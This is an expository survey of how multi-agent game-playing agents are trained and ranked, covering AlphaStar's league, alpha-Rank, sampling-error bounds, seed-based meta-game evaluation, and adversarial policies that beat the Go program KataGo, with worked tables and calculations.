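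Balduzzi and colleagues tested rectified Nash response on two games with many cycles. Their version of Blotto has ten coins and three areas, and whoever wins more areas wins. In differentiable Lotto, each player places servers on a plane and divides one unit of capacity among them, and nine customers favour the servers closest to them. With the same number of calls to the training algorithm, rectified Nash response produced stronger populations than double oracle, fictitious play and self-play. Double oracle and fictitious play were about equal. Self-play did worst when only its final agent counted. With all its agents included, it was still last in Lotto but slightly ahead of double oracle and fictitious play in Blotto.

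These comparisons set one trained population against another, and neither necessarily contains the strategies that would do best against the other. In Blotto the researchers could have checked every strategy, because there are only 66 ways to divide the coins. They also note that the algorithm can fail when every agent has a weakness that no other agent shares, because it can then fill the population with specialists that each exploit one opponent and are useless against the rest.

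### Twelve learners and 900 players

StarCraft is much harder to explore. A player has about 10^26 possible choices at each step and can't see most of what the opponent is doing. An agent that has learned to fight with ground troops will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, so trial and error tends to stay with what already works. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues therefore first trained networks to imitate 971,000 recorded games between good human players (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). These networks already ranked above 84% of human players. Reinforcement learning started from them and penalized agents for straying too far from their style of play.

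Twelve agents then learned at the same time, four for each of the game's three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg). They were of three types:

| | Main agents (3) | Main exploiters (3) | League exploiters (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Beat everyone | Find weaknesses in the main agents | Find weaknesses shared by the whole league |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Current main agents, or earlier versions if the current ones are too strong | All past players |
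| A frozen copy joins the league | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Return to the imitation network | Never | After every copy | After a quarter of copies |

Each frozen copy became a new player with its own row and column in the payoff table. After 44 days of training on 32 specialised processors per learner, the league had almost 900 players.

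A central program kept an estimate of the payoff table and used it to choose opponents. If w(B) is the learner's current win rate against player B, the program chose B with probability

f(w(B)) / the sum of f(w(C)) over all candidates C.

The usual choice of f was (1 − w)^k, where k is an adjustable positive number. This favours the opponents that the learner finds hardest. Learners that were struggling used w(1 − w) instead, which favours opponents at their own level. Suppose a learner beats X in 90% of games, Y in 50% and Z in 20%:

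| Weighting | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| (1 − w)^2 | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| w(1 − w) | 18% | 50% | 32% |

Equal weighting would waste a third of the games on an opponent the learner nearly always beats. In a league of hundreds of players, it would also let a learner ignore a rare but effective counter-strategy, because losing to one player barely lowers the average.

The league uses its table for the same purpose as policy-space response oracles do, but its mixtures aren't equilibria. Each learner has its own mixture, and the main agents keep improving the same network instead of training a new one each round.

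Vinyals and colleagues tested these choices in shorter experiments on one map, with Protoss only. Main agents that played half their games against themselves and half against hard past opponents reached an internal Elo rating of 1540. Agents trained by self-play alone reached 1519 but forgot more. Their win rate against the past version they did worst against averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for agents trained on both kinds of games. Adding main exploiters to the league raised the main agents' rating to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824.

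### Using the equilibrium to track progress

To check whether training was cycling through the same strategies, Vinyals and colleagues computed the equilibrium of the league's payoff table at successive points in training. Most of the weight was always on recent players. Player 40, for example, had weight from its creation on day 20 until newer agents dominated it five days later. If the main agents had been forgetting how to beat old strategies, old players would have regained weight.

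An equilibrium can also help choose which agents to use. DeepMind (2019) describes the output of an earlier league as a Nash distribution of agents for matches against professionals. That version won all ten games in two series against professionals in December 2018, but it had looser limits on its speed and could see more of the map at once than the final AlphaStar.

The equilibrium is limited evidence of progress because the main agents had trained against the players in the table. Vinyals and colleagues therefore also tested the main agents against 17 others kept out of the league, each trained to follow a particular strategy such as an early attack with cannons. The main agents improved against these during training too. The final versions also played anonymously on the game's public server, where they reached ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, higher than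 99.8% of ranked human players. The paper acknowledges that these games don't measure how AlphaStar would do against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

If only win rates of at least 70% count as wins, the table also contains about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that include an exploiter, and about 200 among main agents alone. Part of this gap arises because many more of the possible trios include an exploiter. But if about 250 of the 900 players were main agents, roughly one in 13,000 trios of main agents formed a cycle, compared with one in 40 of the other trios, so cycles were still more than 300 times as common in trios with an exploiter.

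The training rules may explain much of this difference. A main exploiter only has to beat main agents, so an old league exploiter may beat it easily. If the main agent beats that league exploiter, the three form a cycle. Main agents train against all past players, so later ones tend to beat earlier ones.

### Why the early agents look built to lose

In the board games, the lower tip of the spinning top came mostly from programs that tried to lose. No AlphaStar agent tried to lose, but the league's payoff table also has a lower tip. In an appendix, Czarnecki and colleagues explain that the first agents behave as if designed to lose. All later agents trained to beat the first ones, which never trained against them. Cycles appeared as exploiters joined the league. Czarnecki and colleagues conclude that the table describes the geometry of AlphaStar's league and not necessarily that of StarCraft.

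Even a game without any skill can produce a table with a clear order. One example is a huge set of strategies in which a single coin toss for each pair decides which of the two always wins. Three strategies picked at random form a cycle a quarter of the time. A population can be built from this set by drawing strategies at random and keeping one only if it beats every agent already in the population. Finding the tenth agent takes 512 draws on average, but in the finished table every agent beats all the earlier ones, so there are no cycles. Yet against the full set of strategies, the first and tenth agents each win about half the time.

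Adding exploiters would bring cycles back. If, after each agent joins, we draw an exploiter that only has to beat that newest agent, it has an even chance of beating each older agent. Whenever an older agent beats the exploiter, the three form a cycle, because the exploiter beats the newest agent and the newest agent beats the older one. Each exploiter therefore forms cycles with about half of the older agents, while the agents that had to beat everyone never form a cycle among themselves. StarCraft does reward skill, as AlphaStar's results against humans confirm, but this example shows that the order among main agents and the cycles among exploiters could arise even if the game did not reward skill.

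A different sample of StarCraft agents could produce a quite different payoff table. If researchers trained many weak agents separately, without training any of them to beat the others, the agents would win some games against one another and lose some, so there would probably be many cycles at low skill levels. Czarnecki and colleagues expect that a more even sample of weak strategies would produce a cone, wide at the bottom and narrow at the top. A table of only the final agents from many separate leagues would contain no weak agents. Because every AlphaStar agent started by imitating people and was penalized for playing differently, strategies unlike human play are probably rare in the league.

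Training history can affect rankings as well as shapes. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares several recipes for training agents to play a card game with chance and hidden information. One recipe ranked near the bottom in a playoff among 20 of the trained agents, but first against each of four outside opponents: a random player, a program of hand-written rules and two language models. Late in training, its agents had played nearly 60% of their games against fixed opponents, about twice the share for one of the other recipes. The paper suggests that practice against very different fixed opponents prepared them for unfamiliar play but made them somewhat weaker within the league. Which ranking is more useful depends on whom the agents will face.

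Even in a single line of successive agents, a later agent may lose to an earlier one. *ShuttleArena* (2026) reports that later versions of a simulated badminton player usually beat earlier ones, and suggests that differences in tactical style explain the exceptions. Each win rate is based on 200 rallies, so rates near 50% are uncertain by about seven percentage points either way, and some of the exceptions between similar versions could be chance.

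### Scoring a growing population

A table's equilibrium can give a poor impression of what its agents could do together. After one round of the rock-paper-scissors example, the population is rock and paper. How vulnerable it looks depends on the mixture:

| Mixture of rock and paper | Most that any throw earns against it |
|---|---|
| All paper, the equilibrium of the two-agent table | 1 (scissors) |
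| Equal weights | 1/2 (paper) |
| One third rock, two thirds paper | 1/3 (paper or scissors) |

Wang, Ma and Wellman (2022), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, argue that a score should describe the population, not the mixture the method chose. They recommend using the lowest regret that any mixture of the population's agents has in the underlying game, which is 1/3 here. Adding agents can't raise this score, and it is zero exactly when some mixture of the agents is an equilibrium of the underlying game.

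Earlier studies, including the 2017 paper that introduced the loop, scored each method with its own mixture. Double oracle would then score 1 and fictitious play 1/2 after the first round, although both have found the same two strategies. Wang and colleagues show the effect of this choice in Leduc poker, a simplified two-player poker game. Projected replicator dynamics, the 2017 paper's way of giving every agent a minimum share, seemed far better than double oracle when each method was scored with its own mixture, but only slightly better when both were scored with the same kind of mixture.

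Finding the least-regret mixture requires best responses from the underlying game, which take a lot of computation. Researchers often pool the agents from all the methods and look for best responses only among them. As in any restricted game, this gives only a lower bound on the true regret, and the bound can be much closer for some methods than for others. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, fictitious play had higher regret than the competing method in the full game but lower regret when measured against the pool. The Blotto and Lotto comparisons could be wrong in the same way, since they also use only agents that the methods produced.

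Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call the least-regret score "population exploitability" and use it to decide which agent to add. They prove that for any method that computes its mixture from the table alone, and any number N, there is a game with N strategies in which the loop either never finds an equilibrium or finds one only after adding all N strategies. This can happen even if the game has an equilibrium that uses only one strategy, so a large population doesn't prove that a game needs many strategies.

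The algorithm draws several mixtures, trains a response to each, and estimates the population exploitability that would result from adding each response. It keeps the response with the lowest estimate, along with an opponent trained during the evaluation. On Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards for prizes, its population exploitability was 0.046 after 153.6 million steps of play, compared with 0.193 for double oracle and 0.132 for the best of the other methods.

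These scores are estimates, because exact best responses in the 13-card version take too much computation to find. The new method's score fell to 0.056 halfway through training and then rose to 0.084. The true value can't rise as the population grows, so the increase must be estimation error, but it is only about a third of the method's final lead.

A simpler check for a single trained agent is to freeze it and train a new opponent against it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this in a fighting game with the highest-rated agent from each of several training methods. League training and policy-space response oracles generally made agents harder to exploit than the single-player training they started from, but the new opponent still learned to beat the league's highest-rated agent in about 94% of games.

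## Simulated soccer and poker agents: rankings from noisy tables

Players who start away from an equilibrium may never reach it. For example, among the Go programs Zen, value-only AlphaGo and policy-only AlphaGo, replicator dynamics circle the equilibrium without settling. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method used to map games from their response graphs. It ranks agents by how much time an evolving population spends with each, which gives a sensible ranking even when the population never settles. The method also covers games that have more than two players or aren't zero-sum, which may have several equilibria that can be hard to compute.

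### How α-Rank works

α-Rank imagines a population of m individuals who all use the same agent. The paper sets m to 50. Now and then one individual, the mutant, switches to another agent at random. Individuals also copy one another. At each step the model picks two of them, and the first adopts the second's agent with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−αd)),

where d is the second individual's payoff minus the first's. In a symmetric two-player game, these are the payoffs that the two agents earn against each other. An agent that wins 70% of its games against another therefore has an advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The number α, called the ranking intensity, controls how much payoffs matter. At α = 0, copying is a coin toss. At large α, individuals almost always copy a better agent and almost never a worse one.

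The number of mutants rises or falls by one at a time. If d is the mutants' advantage over everyone else, a fall is q = e^(−αd) times as likely as a rise. Starting from a single mutant, the chance that mutants take over the whole population before they die out is

ρ = 1 / (1 + q + q² + … + q^(m−1)).

If the two agents are equally good, q is 1 and the chance is 1/m.

The model assumes that mutations are so rare that each takeover attempt ends before the next begins. The population therefore uses a single agent nearly all the time and occasionally jumps from one to another. With n agents, the mutant is equally likely to use any of the n − 1 others, so each mutation moves the population from its current agent to a particular new one with probability ρ/(n − 1). The jumps form a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Every jump has some chance of happening,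 so the share of time spent with each agent settles at a value that doesn't depend on where the population started. These shares, called the chain's stationary distribution, are the α-Rank scores.

In the Go trio, the value-only version has an advantage of 0.4 over the policy-only version, which has an advantage of 1 over Zen, which has an advantage of 0.2 over the value-only version. At α = 1, a value-only mutant takes over a policy-only population 33% of the time, a policy-only mutant takes over from Zen 63% of the time, and a Zen mutant takes over from the value-only version 18% of the time. Jumps in the opposite direction are so rare that they hardly matter. The shares of time are therefore proportional to 1/0.18 for the value-only version, 1/0.33 for the policy-only version and 1/0.63 for Zen. The table compares these scores with the other ways of judging the trio:

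| | Value-only | Policy-only | Zen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 0.033 | 0.100 | −0.133 |
| Weight in the equilibrium mixture | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| α-Rank score, α = 0.01 | 0.346 | 0.363 | 0.291 |
| α = 0.1 | 0.488 | 0.368 | 0.144 |
| α = 1 | 0.544 | 0.299 | 0.156 |
| α = 10 | 0.364 | 0.321 | 0.315 |
| α = 100 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The policy-only version ranks first by the averages and last by the equilibrium. α-Rank agrees with the averages when α is very small, as it does for any symmetric zero-sum table. At intermediate values of α it gives a third ranking, and at large values all three programs tie. At that point a better mutant always takes over and a worse one never does, so the size of each margin no longer matters.

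Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend using a large α, raising it until the ranking stops changing. The population then spends almost all its time in groups of agents that it can't leave by switching to something better. A symmetric zero-sum table without ties has exactly one such group, but other games can have several. In Battle of the Sexes, two people prefer different outings but would rather go together than apart, so each joint outing is its own group. With an infinite α, the population would stay in whichever group it reached first. A large but finite α lets it leave very rarely, which is enough to make the scores unique.

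α-Rank ties the three agents in the Go trio, but adding a duplicate breaks the tie. With a second copy of Zen in the table, mutants that can displace the value-only version appear twice as often. At large α, the value-only version's score falls to 0.2, the policy-only version's rises to 0.4, and each copy of Zen gets 0.2. α-Rank is therefore not clone-invariant, whereas the trio's Nash averages would stay the same.

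### Soccer, chess and poker

Omidshafiei and colleagues applied the method to ten agents, trained with different variants of one method, that play two-against-two soccer in a physics simulator. Six had positive scores at large α: C (0.42), A (0.17), B (0.16), G (0.14), J (0.07) and F (0.04). The agents' creators had also singled out the top three as the strongest. The table contained many cycles, so the population divided its time among several agents, whereas in the ranking of seven AlphaGo versions it spent all its time on full AlphaGo. Winning margins have no effect at large α, so C's lead reflects which agents beat which others and how often the population passes through each.

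They also ranked 56 snapshots from the training of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The final snapshot ranked first, with a score of 0.39. One from 86% of the way through training ranked fifth, ahead of several later ones.

Poker required a different version of α-Rank's model, with a separate population for each seat, because each seat has its own strategies. A state of the Markov chain is a line-up with one strategy per seat, and each jump changes the strategy in one seat. In three-player Kuhn poker, each player had four strategies, numbered 0 to 3, which gave 4³ = 64 line-ups. Strategy 0 was random play, and each later strategy was an approximate best response to the opponents' earlier ones. The line-up (2, 3, 3) ranked first with a score of 0.22, ahead of (3, 3, 3), in which everyone used their newest strategy, with 0.14. In the four-player game, the line-up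 of newest strategies ranked fifth of 256. α-Rank scores whole line-ups here, so the scores don't directly rank individual strategies.

The calculation's running time grows with the cube of the number of line-ups. Omidshafiei and colleagues rightly contrast this with computing equilibria, for which no fast general method is known outside special cases such as two-player zero-sum games. But the number of line-ups grows quickly as players are added, and ten players with four strategies each have more than a million.

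Ranking line-ups also makes sense when the agents are teammates. Koliou and Vouros (2025), in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, trained agents with different styles of play to colour a graph together, built the payoff table from simulations, and used α-Rank to find combinations of styles that last. They intended this for partners who learned separately and must choose a style that works with the others.

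The last poker example was Leduc poker, with three strategies for each of two players, all trained with policy-space response oracles. Tuyls and colleagues published the payoffs, which are in chips, with the first player's listed first. Both players can lose because the game penalises illegal moves.

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.26, 0.02 | −2.06, −1.72 | −1.65, −1.43 |
| B | −4.77, −0.13 | −4.02, −3.54 | −5.96, −2.30 |
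| C | −2.71, −1.77 | −2.52, −2.94 | −6.10, 1.06 |

α-Rank gives the line-up of A and D a score of 1. The first player does best with A whatever the second player does, and the second player's best reply to A is D.

That clear result depends on some small differences. Against D, A is only 0.45 chips better than C. Each payoff is an average of 100 plays, whose outcomes can range from −13 to 13. If outcomes typically differ from their average by 4 chips, the standard error of the difference is 0.57 chips, so C could easily be the better reply. Reversing this one comparison would replace the stable line-up of A and D with a cycle in which the first player switches from A to C, the second from D to F, the first back to A and the second back to D.

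### From errors in payoffs to errors in equilibria

Equilibria have a guarantee against sampling error that rankings lack. Tuyls and colleagues prove that if every payoff in the empirical game is within ε of its true value, then an equilibrium of the empirical game is a 2ε-equilibrium of the restricted game, meaning that no player could gain more than 2ε by switching strategies.

The proof takes a few lines. Keep the other players' mixtures fixed. Write r(x) for a player's exact expected payoff from a mixture x, and r̂(x) for the estimate of it from the table. Both are weighted averages of payoffs, so they differ by at most ε. If x is the player's equilibrium mixture in the empirical game and y is any alternative, then

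r(y) ≤ r̂(y) + ε ≤ r̂(x) + ε ≤ r(x) + 2ε.

The first and last steps each use the limit on errors. The middle step holds because y can't beat x in the empirical game.

To find how likely it is that every error is below ε, Tuyls and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. It states that the average of n independent results between 0 and 1 is off by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2ε²n). They apply it to the AlphaGo versions R+P, V+P and R+V. R+P beat both of the others, so it is an equilibrium of their table by itself. For ε = 0.15, the calculation is:

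| Pairing | Games | Largest chance of an error of 0.15 or more |
|---|---|---|
| R+P against R+V | 63 | 11.7% |
| R+P against V+P | 65 | 10.7% |
| V+P against R+V | 133 | 0.5% |

The chance that all three estimates are accurate is at least 0.883 × 0.893 × 0.995 = 0.78. If they are, no player can gain more than 0.30 by switching away from R+P, on a scale where a loss is 0 and a win is 1. This guarantee is weak because it doesn't rule out an agent that wins 80% of its games against R+P, which would gain 0.30 over the 0.50 that R+P gets against itself.

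The same inequality gives the number of games needed for a stronger guarantee. To be 95% sure that all three win rates are within 0.05, each must be within 0.05 with probability 0.95^(1/3), or about 98.3%. Then 2e^(−0.005n) must be at most 0.01695, which requires about 954 games per pairing. The paper's general formula omits a factor of two and would give 816. The requirement grows slowly with the number of agents. All seven AlphaGo versions would need about 1,340 games for each of their 21 pairings. It grows much faster with accuracy, since halving the margin of error ε quadruples the number of games.

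Leduc poker needs far more plays because its outcomes span 26 chips. Tuyls and colleagues calculate that estimating every payoff to within 0.05 chips with 95% confidence would take 886,000 plays per line-up. With the 100 plays they had, they could guarantee only that the errors were below 4.7 chips at the same confidence level, and most of the payoffs are smaller than that.

These bounds are conservative because they must hold for any table. Balduzzi and colleagues proved a tighter bound of ε for symmetric zero-sum tables. It applies to Go because r(x) is exactly one half when both players use the same mixture, so it does not need to be estimated.

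V+P won 39% of its 65 games against R+P. If its true win rate were 80%, the chance of a result this low would be less than one in a hundred billion. The observed results therefore rule out a gain of 0.30 far more firmly than the general bound does.

The theorem of Tuyls and colleagues also doesn't extend to the underlying game of Go, however many games the agents play. They call the game they are approximating the "true underlying game", but the theorem compares two tables with the same agents in them, so in the terms used here it connects the empirical game only to the restricted game. The published results include a counterexample to applying its guarantee to Go itself. Full AlphaGo won 95% of its games against R+P, so a player who could switch to full AlphaGo would gain 0.45, more than the maximum of 0.30 in the guarantee.

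### Which pairs should play next

A ranking can be inaccurate even when the regret is small. If the value-only version had won its five-game match against Zen instead of losing it, its score at large α would have been 1 instead of 1/3, because it would have beaten both other programs. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues study how many plays α-Rank needs and how to choose them in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*.

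At large α, the ranking depends only on which of two payoffs is higher in each comparison that a player might make. Rowland and colleagues prove that all these comparisons are correct with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of plays for each line-up exceeds

8 M² log(2LK/δ) / Δ².

Here M is the largest possible payoff in absolute value, K is the number of players, L is the number of line-ups, and Δ is the smallest difference between two payoffs that a player compares. If the published win rates for the Go trio were exact, Δ would be 0.1. For example, Zen wins 60% of games against the value-only version, which wins 50% against a copy of itself. With payoffs from −1/2 to 1/2, nine line-ups and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,316 games per line-up.

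The formula has limited practical use because Δ is unknown until the games have taken place. It also demands as many games for lopsided pairings as for close ones. Rowland and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm called ResponseGraphUCB, which works as follows:

1. List every comparison that α-Rank needs.
2. Keep a confidence interval for each payoff.
3. Play a line-up that appears in an unsettled comparison, and update its interval.
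4. Remove a comparison from the list when its two intervals no longer overlap.
5. Stop when the list is empty.

In step 3, the algorithm can pick the next line-up at random, favour line-ups with few plays so far, favour those that appear in many unsettled comparisons, or stay with one comparison until it is settled. If two payoffs are exactly equal, no method is guaranteed to finish.

The researchers tested the algorithm on the ten soccer agents. They drew each winner at random according to the published win rates instead of running new matches, so they knew the correct answer. Each of the two players had 45 pairs of agents to compare against each of ten opponents, or 900 comparisons in total. The stricter stopping rules used the entire budget of 100,000 plays, an average of 1,000 per line-up. In tests on small random games, relaxed versions of the rules needed roughly a tenth as many plays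 and still got most comparisons right.

In the soccer test, requiring more confidence sometimes produced more errors. When the algorithm stayed with each comparison until it was settled, a few close ones used most of the budget, and many others received hardly any plays. With a looser standard, the algorithm moved on sooner and got more comparisons right overall. A rule that requires near-ties to be settled is therefore risky when the budget is fixed.

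Many comparisons also have no effect on the final ranking. Among the seven AlphaGo versions, full AlphaGo beats each of the other six, so it gets a score of 1 at large α regardless of the results in the remaining 15 pairings. An evaluator who only needs to find the winner could stop after confirming those six results, but ResponseGraphUCB would continue until it had resolved the other 15.

Rowland and colleagues also show how to put a confidence interval around each agent's score. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest score the agent could have if every payoff stayed inside its own interval. An agent's score equals one divided by the average time the population takes to return to it, so finding these two scores means finding the longest and shortest average return times. Standard planning methods can do this without listing every possible table.

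The Go trio's scores can be worked out by hand. The 95% intervals for the win rates make two of the three winners fairly clear, but leave open whether Zen or the value-only version is better. All three scores are 1/3 if Zen is better, but if the value-only version is better, it scores 1 and the others score 0. The value-only version's score could therefore be anywhere from 1/3 to 1, and each of the other two anywhere from 0 to 1/3. The published data can't establish that the three programs tie.

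The researchers repeated this calculation for the soccer agents, with payoff intervals up to 0.2 wide on average, and concluded that the scores were sensitive to uncertainty in the payoffs. For evenly matched agents, a 95% interval that wide requires roughly 100 games per pairing, more than most of the AlphaGo pairings discussed here had.

A smaller α makes the scores less sensitive. At α = 0.01, changing Zen's 3–2 win to a 2–3 loss moves the value-only version's score just from 0.346 to 0.368. But the scores then mostly reflect average payoffs, which α-Rank was meant to improve on. Rowland and colleagues found that, at the larger finite values of α they tested, soccer and three-player Kuhn poker needed around 1,000 plays per line-up for reasonably accurate scores.

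### One algorithm, many agents

All these calculations treat the agents as fixed. But researchers often want to know which training algorithm is better, and the same algorithm produces different agents from different random seeds. The seed determines such things as a network's initial parameters and the random choices made during training. In a negotiation game, one run may produce an agent that opens with generous offers, and another an agent that opens with demanding ones.

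Playing more games between the same two agents can't measure this variation. Suppose the win rate of an algorithm's agents against a fixed opponent varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If a researcher trains one agent and plays 10,000 games, the standard error from the games is only 0.5 points, but the standard error of the result as an estimate of the algorithm's average performance is still about 10 points. Training ten agents and playing 100 games with each reduces the latter error to about 3.5 points with a tenth as many games. However, it requires more training, which usually takes much more computation than playing.

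Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, build a payoff table whose rows are algorithms. They treat each algorithm as a mixture of the agents it could produce, one for each seed. They test the framework on a negotiation game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide three kinds of goods. Each player has private values for the goods, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each. If they never agree, both get nothing.

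The study compared 17 entrants, of which 14 used trained networks and three followed simple rules, such as never accepting an offer. Li and Wellman used ten seeds for each, which made 170 agents. They estimated the payoff for every pair of agents from 20,000 simulated negotiations, then measured the effect of seeds by resampling:

1. For each algorithm, draw ten seeds at random from its ten, with repeats allowed.
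2. Average the payoffs over the drawn seeds to make a table of 17 rows and 17 columns.
3. Compute the table's maximum-entropy equilibrium and each algorithm's regret against it.
4. Repeat a million times, and use the spread of the results to make 95% intervals.

Statisticians call this bootstrapping. Drawing whole seeds matters because the payoffs in a table aren't independent. An unusually good training run raises an agent's payoffs against every opponent, and drawing each payoff separately would hide this.

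Li and Wellman measured regret in points and tested two versions of the game. One allowed ten rounds without any cost for delay. The other allowed 30, but each round had a 12.5% chance of ending the game without a deal, and agreements lost value over time. The results for six entrants were:

| | No cost for delay | Delay is costly |
|---|---|---|
| R-NaD with added search | 0.002 ± 0.020 | 0.000 ± 0.001 |
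| G-Search | 0.010 ± 0.046 | 0.005 ± 0.033 |
| R-NaD | 0.045 ± 0.043 | 0.045 ± 0.010 |
| VA-Search | 0.092 ± 0.023 | 0.075 ± 0.023 |
| Policy-space response oracles, final mixture | 0.417 ± 0.055 | 0.488 ± 0.056 |
| Policy-space response oracles, newest agents only | 0.414 ± 0.051 | 0.906 ± 0.213 |

R-NaD is a form of self-play that DeepMind used to train an agent for the board game Stratego. G-Search and VA-Search look ahead through possible continuations of the negotiation, both in training and in play. The top four entrants ranked in the same order in both games, ahead of the other 13. The gap between these four and policy-space response oracles is much larger than the intervals, so it is unlikely to come from lucky seeds. The order of the top two is uncertain. In the game without a penalty for delay, ranking by plain average reverses it, with G-Search at 6.215 and R-NaD with search at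 6.158.

The last two rows come from the same training method but differ in which agents play at the end. In the game that penalized delay, using only the newest agents instead of a mixture roughly doubled the regret and made the interval almost four times as wide. One possible reason is that a mixture averages out some of the luck in training each agent. But the two options were almost equally variable in the other game, so this isn't a general rule.

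Ten seeds can also miss rare failures. If one training run in 20 goes badly wrong, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten does, and resampling those ten can't reveal the failure. The intervals also describe each algorithm at fixed settings. Li and Wellman adjusted the learning rates beforehand to reduce regret, and an algorithm that needs careful adjustment might do worse on a new game without it.

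## KataGo and the opponents trained to beat it: a strategy missing from the table

More games and more training seeds make the entries of a payoff table more accurate, but they can't add a missing strategy. The Go program KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, is an example. Many professionals and amateurs practise against it and use it to analyse their games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat it. These opponents, called adversaries, beat KataGo even at settings that make it stronger than any human, but they lose to amateurs.

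KataGo learns by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations, measured in visits per move. Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained a much smaller network to play against it, starting from random parameters and learning only from the adversary's own moves. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but had no access to its parameters. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, it advanced, first through later versions and then to deeper search.

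The first adversary took 20 GPU-days to train (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor), about 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search by getting KataGo to pass too early. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented such passes, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the patched program and got a second adversary, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones that it wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures the ring.

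The second adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's budget. An earlier version with about half that training already won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The final version searched 600 visits per move. Its results against the unpatched KataGo were:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
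| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Without search, KataGo plays like a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it surpasses the best humans at about 128 visits, and ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps, but slowly. They gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had gone wrong at a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

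A team member who was a novice at Go beat the same adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The adversary also played over 2,300 games on a public server, where it was ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It was at some disadvantage there because it predicted its human opponents' moves as if KataGo were playing them. Another team member, an expert player, learned the technique from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on the server.

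### One row changes the equilibrium

The table below adds the adversary to a population of KataGo and two humans. It gives the percentage of games the row player wins when KataGo uses 4,096 visits. A dagger marks an assumed or inferred value.

| | KataGo | Top professional | Amateur | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | – | 98† | 100† | 2.7 |
| Top professional | 2† | – | 100† | 100† |
| Amateur | 0† | 0† | – | 90† |
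| Adversary | 97.3 | 0† | 10† | – |

The win rate of about 98% is calculated from Elo ratings. Wang and colleagues put KataGo at about 4,500 points with only 512 visits, while the top human had 3,845. The estimate combines results from several programs. It also assumes that ratings are transitive, which can fail badly, as the adversary shows.

Without the adversary, the players rank in a simple order, and KataGo, which beats both humans, gets all the weight in the equilibrium. Adding the adversary creates a cycle in which KataGo beats the professional, the professional beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. The margins, measured as win rate minus one half, are 0.48, 0.50 and 0.473 respectively, so the new equilibrium puts 0.34 on KataGo, 0.33 each on the professional and the adversary, and still nothing on the amateur.

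The exact values of the assumed entries matter little, because all three margins are close to the maximum of 0.5. If the professional beat the adversary in only 90% of games, KataGo's weight would be 0.30. If KataGo used ten million visits and the other entries stayed the same, its weight would be 0.42.

Adding the adversary to the table barely changes KataGo's average results. Suppose the table had a hundred humans and KataGo beat each of them 99% of the time. Adding the adversary would lower KataGo's average win rate by about one percentage point, but would cut its equilibrium weight by about two thirds.

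Without the adversary, the table contains only part of a cycle, a problem Balduzzi and colleagues warned about in 2019. The professional looks redundant in that table because KataGo does at least as well against everyone. The professional matters only once somebody finds a player that beats KataGo and loses to humans. The adversary would look even more redundant in a table of humans, because it would rank among the beginners.

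A million more games between KataGo and the professional would replace the inferred 98% with an accurate figure, but KataGo would still have all the weight if the adversary were missing from the table. KataGo had played about 57 million training games against itself, and people had used it for three years, but Wang and colleagues know of no earlier case in which anyone exploited these weaknesses.

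Three trained agents also form a cycle without any human player. The first adversary won almost every game against the strongest KataGo network playing without search, but only about 22% against an older, weaker KataGo network, which the strongest network beats.

### Testing a table with newly trained opponents

An agent's exploitability is the most that any strategy in the underlying game can gain against it, compared with what perfect play guarantees. In a symmetric zero-sum game, perfect play guarantees zero, so

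exploitability(i) = the maximum of a(s, i) over all strategies s.

This is also the regret of a player who uses agent i against a copy of i, since that player earns zero. The payoff any single opponent earns against i is a lower bound on i's exploitability.

With only humans and KataGo in the table, the best reply to KataGo is KataGo itself, and the lower bound is zero. Adding the adversary, which won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo, raises the bound to 0.473 out of a possible 0.5. The 95% interval for its win rate is 96.1% to 98.1%, so the bound is still 0.46 at the lower end.

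Finding the exact maximum requires searching the whole game tree, which is impossible for Go. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) instead trains an approximate best response using search and reinforcement learning. In small games, where the exact answer is known, the estimates converge to it. According to Wang and colleagues, the method also beat a version of AlphaZero at Go in 90% of games without search and 65% with 800 visits.

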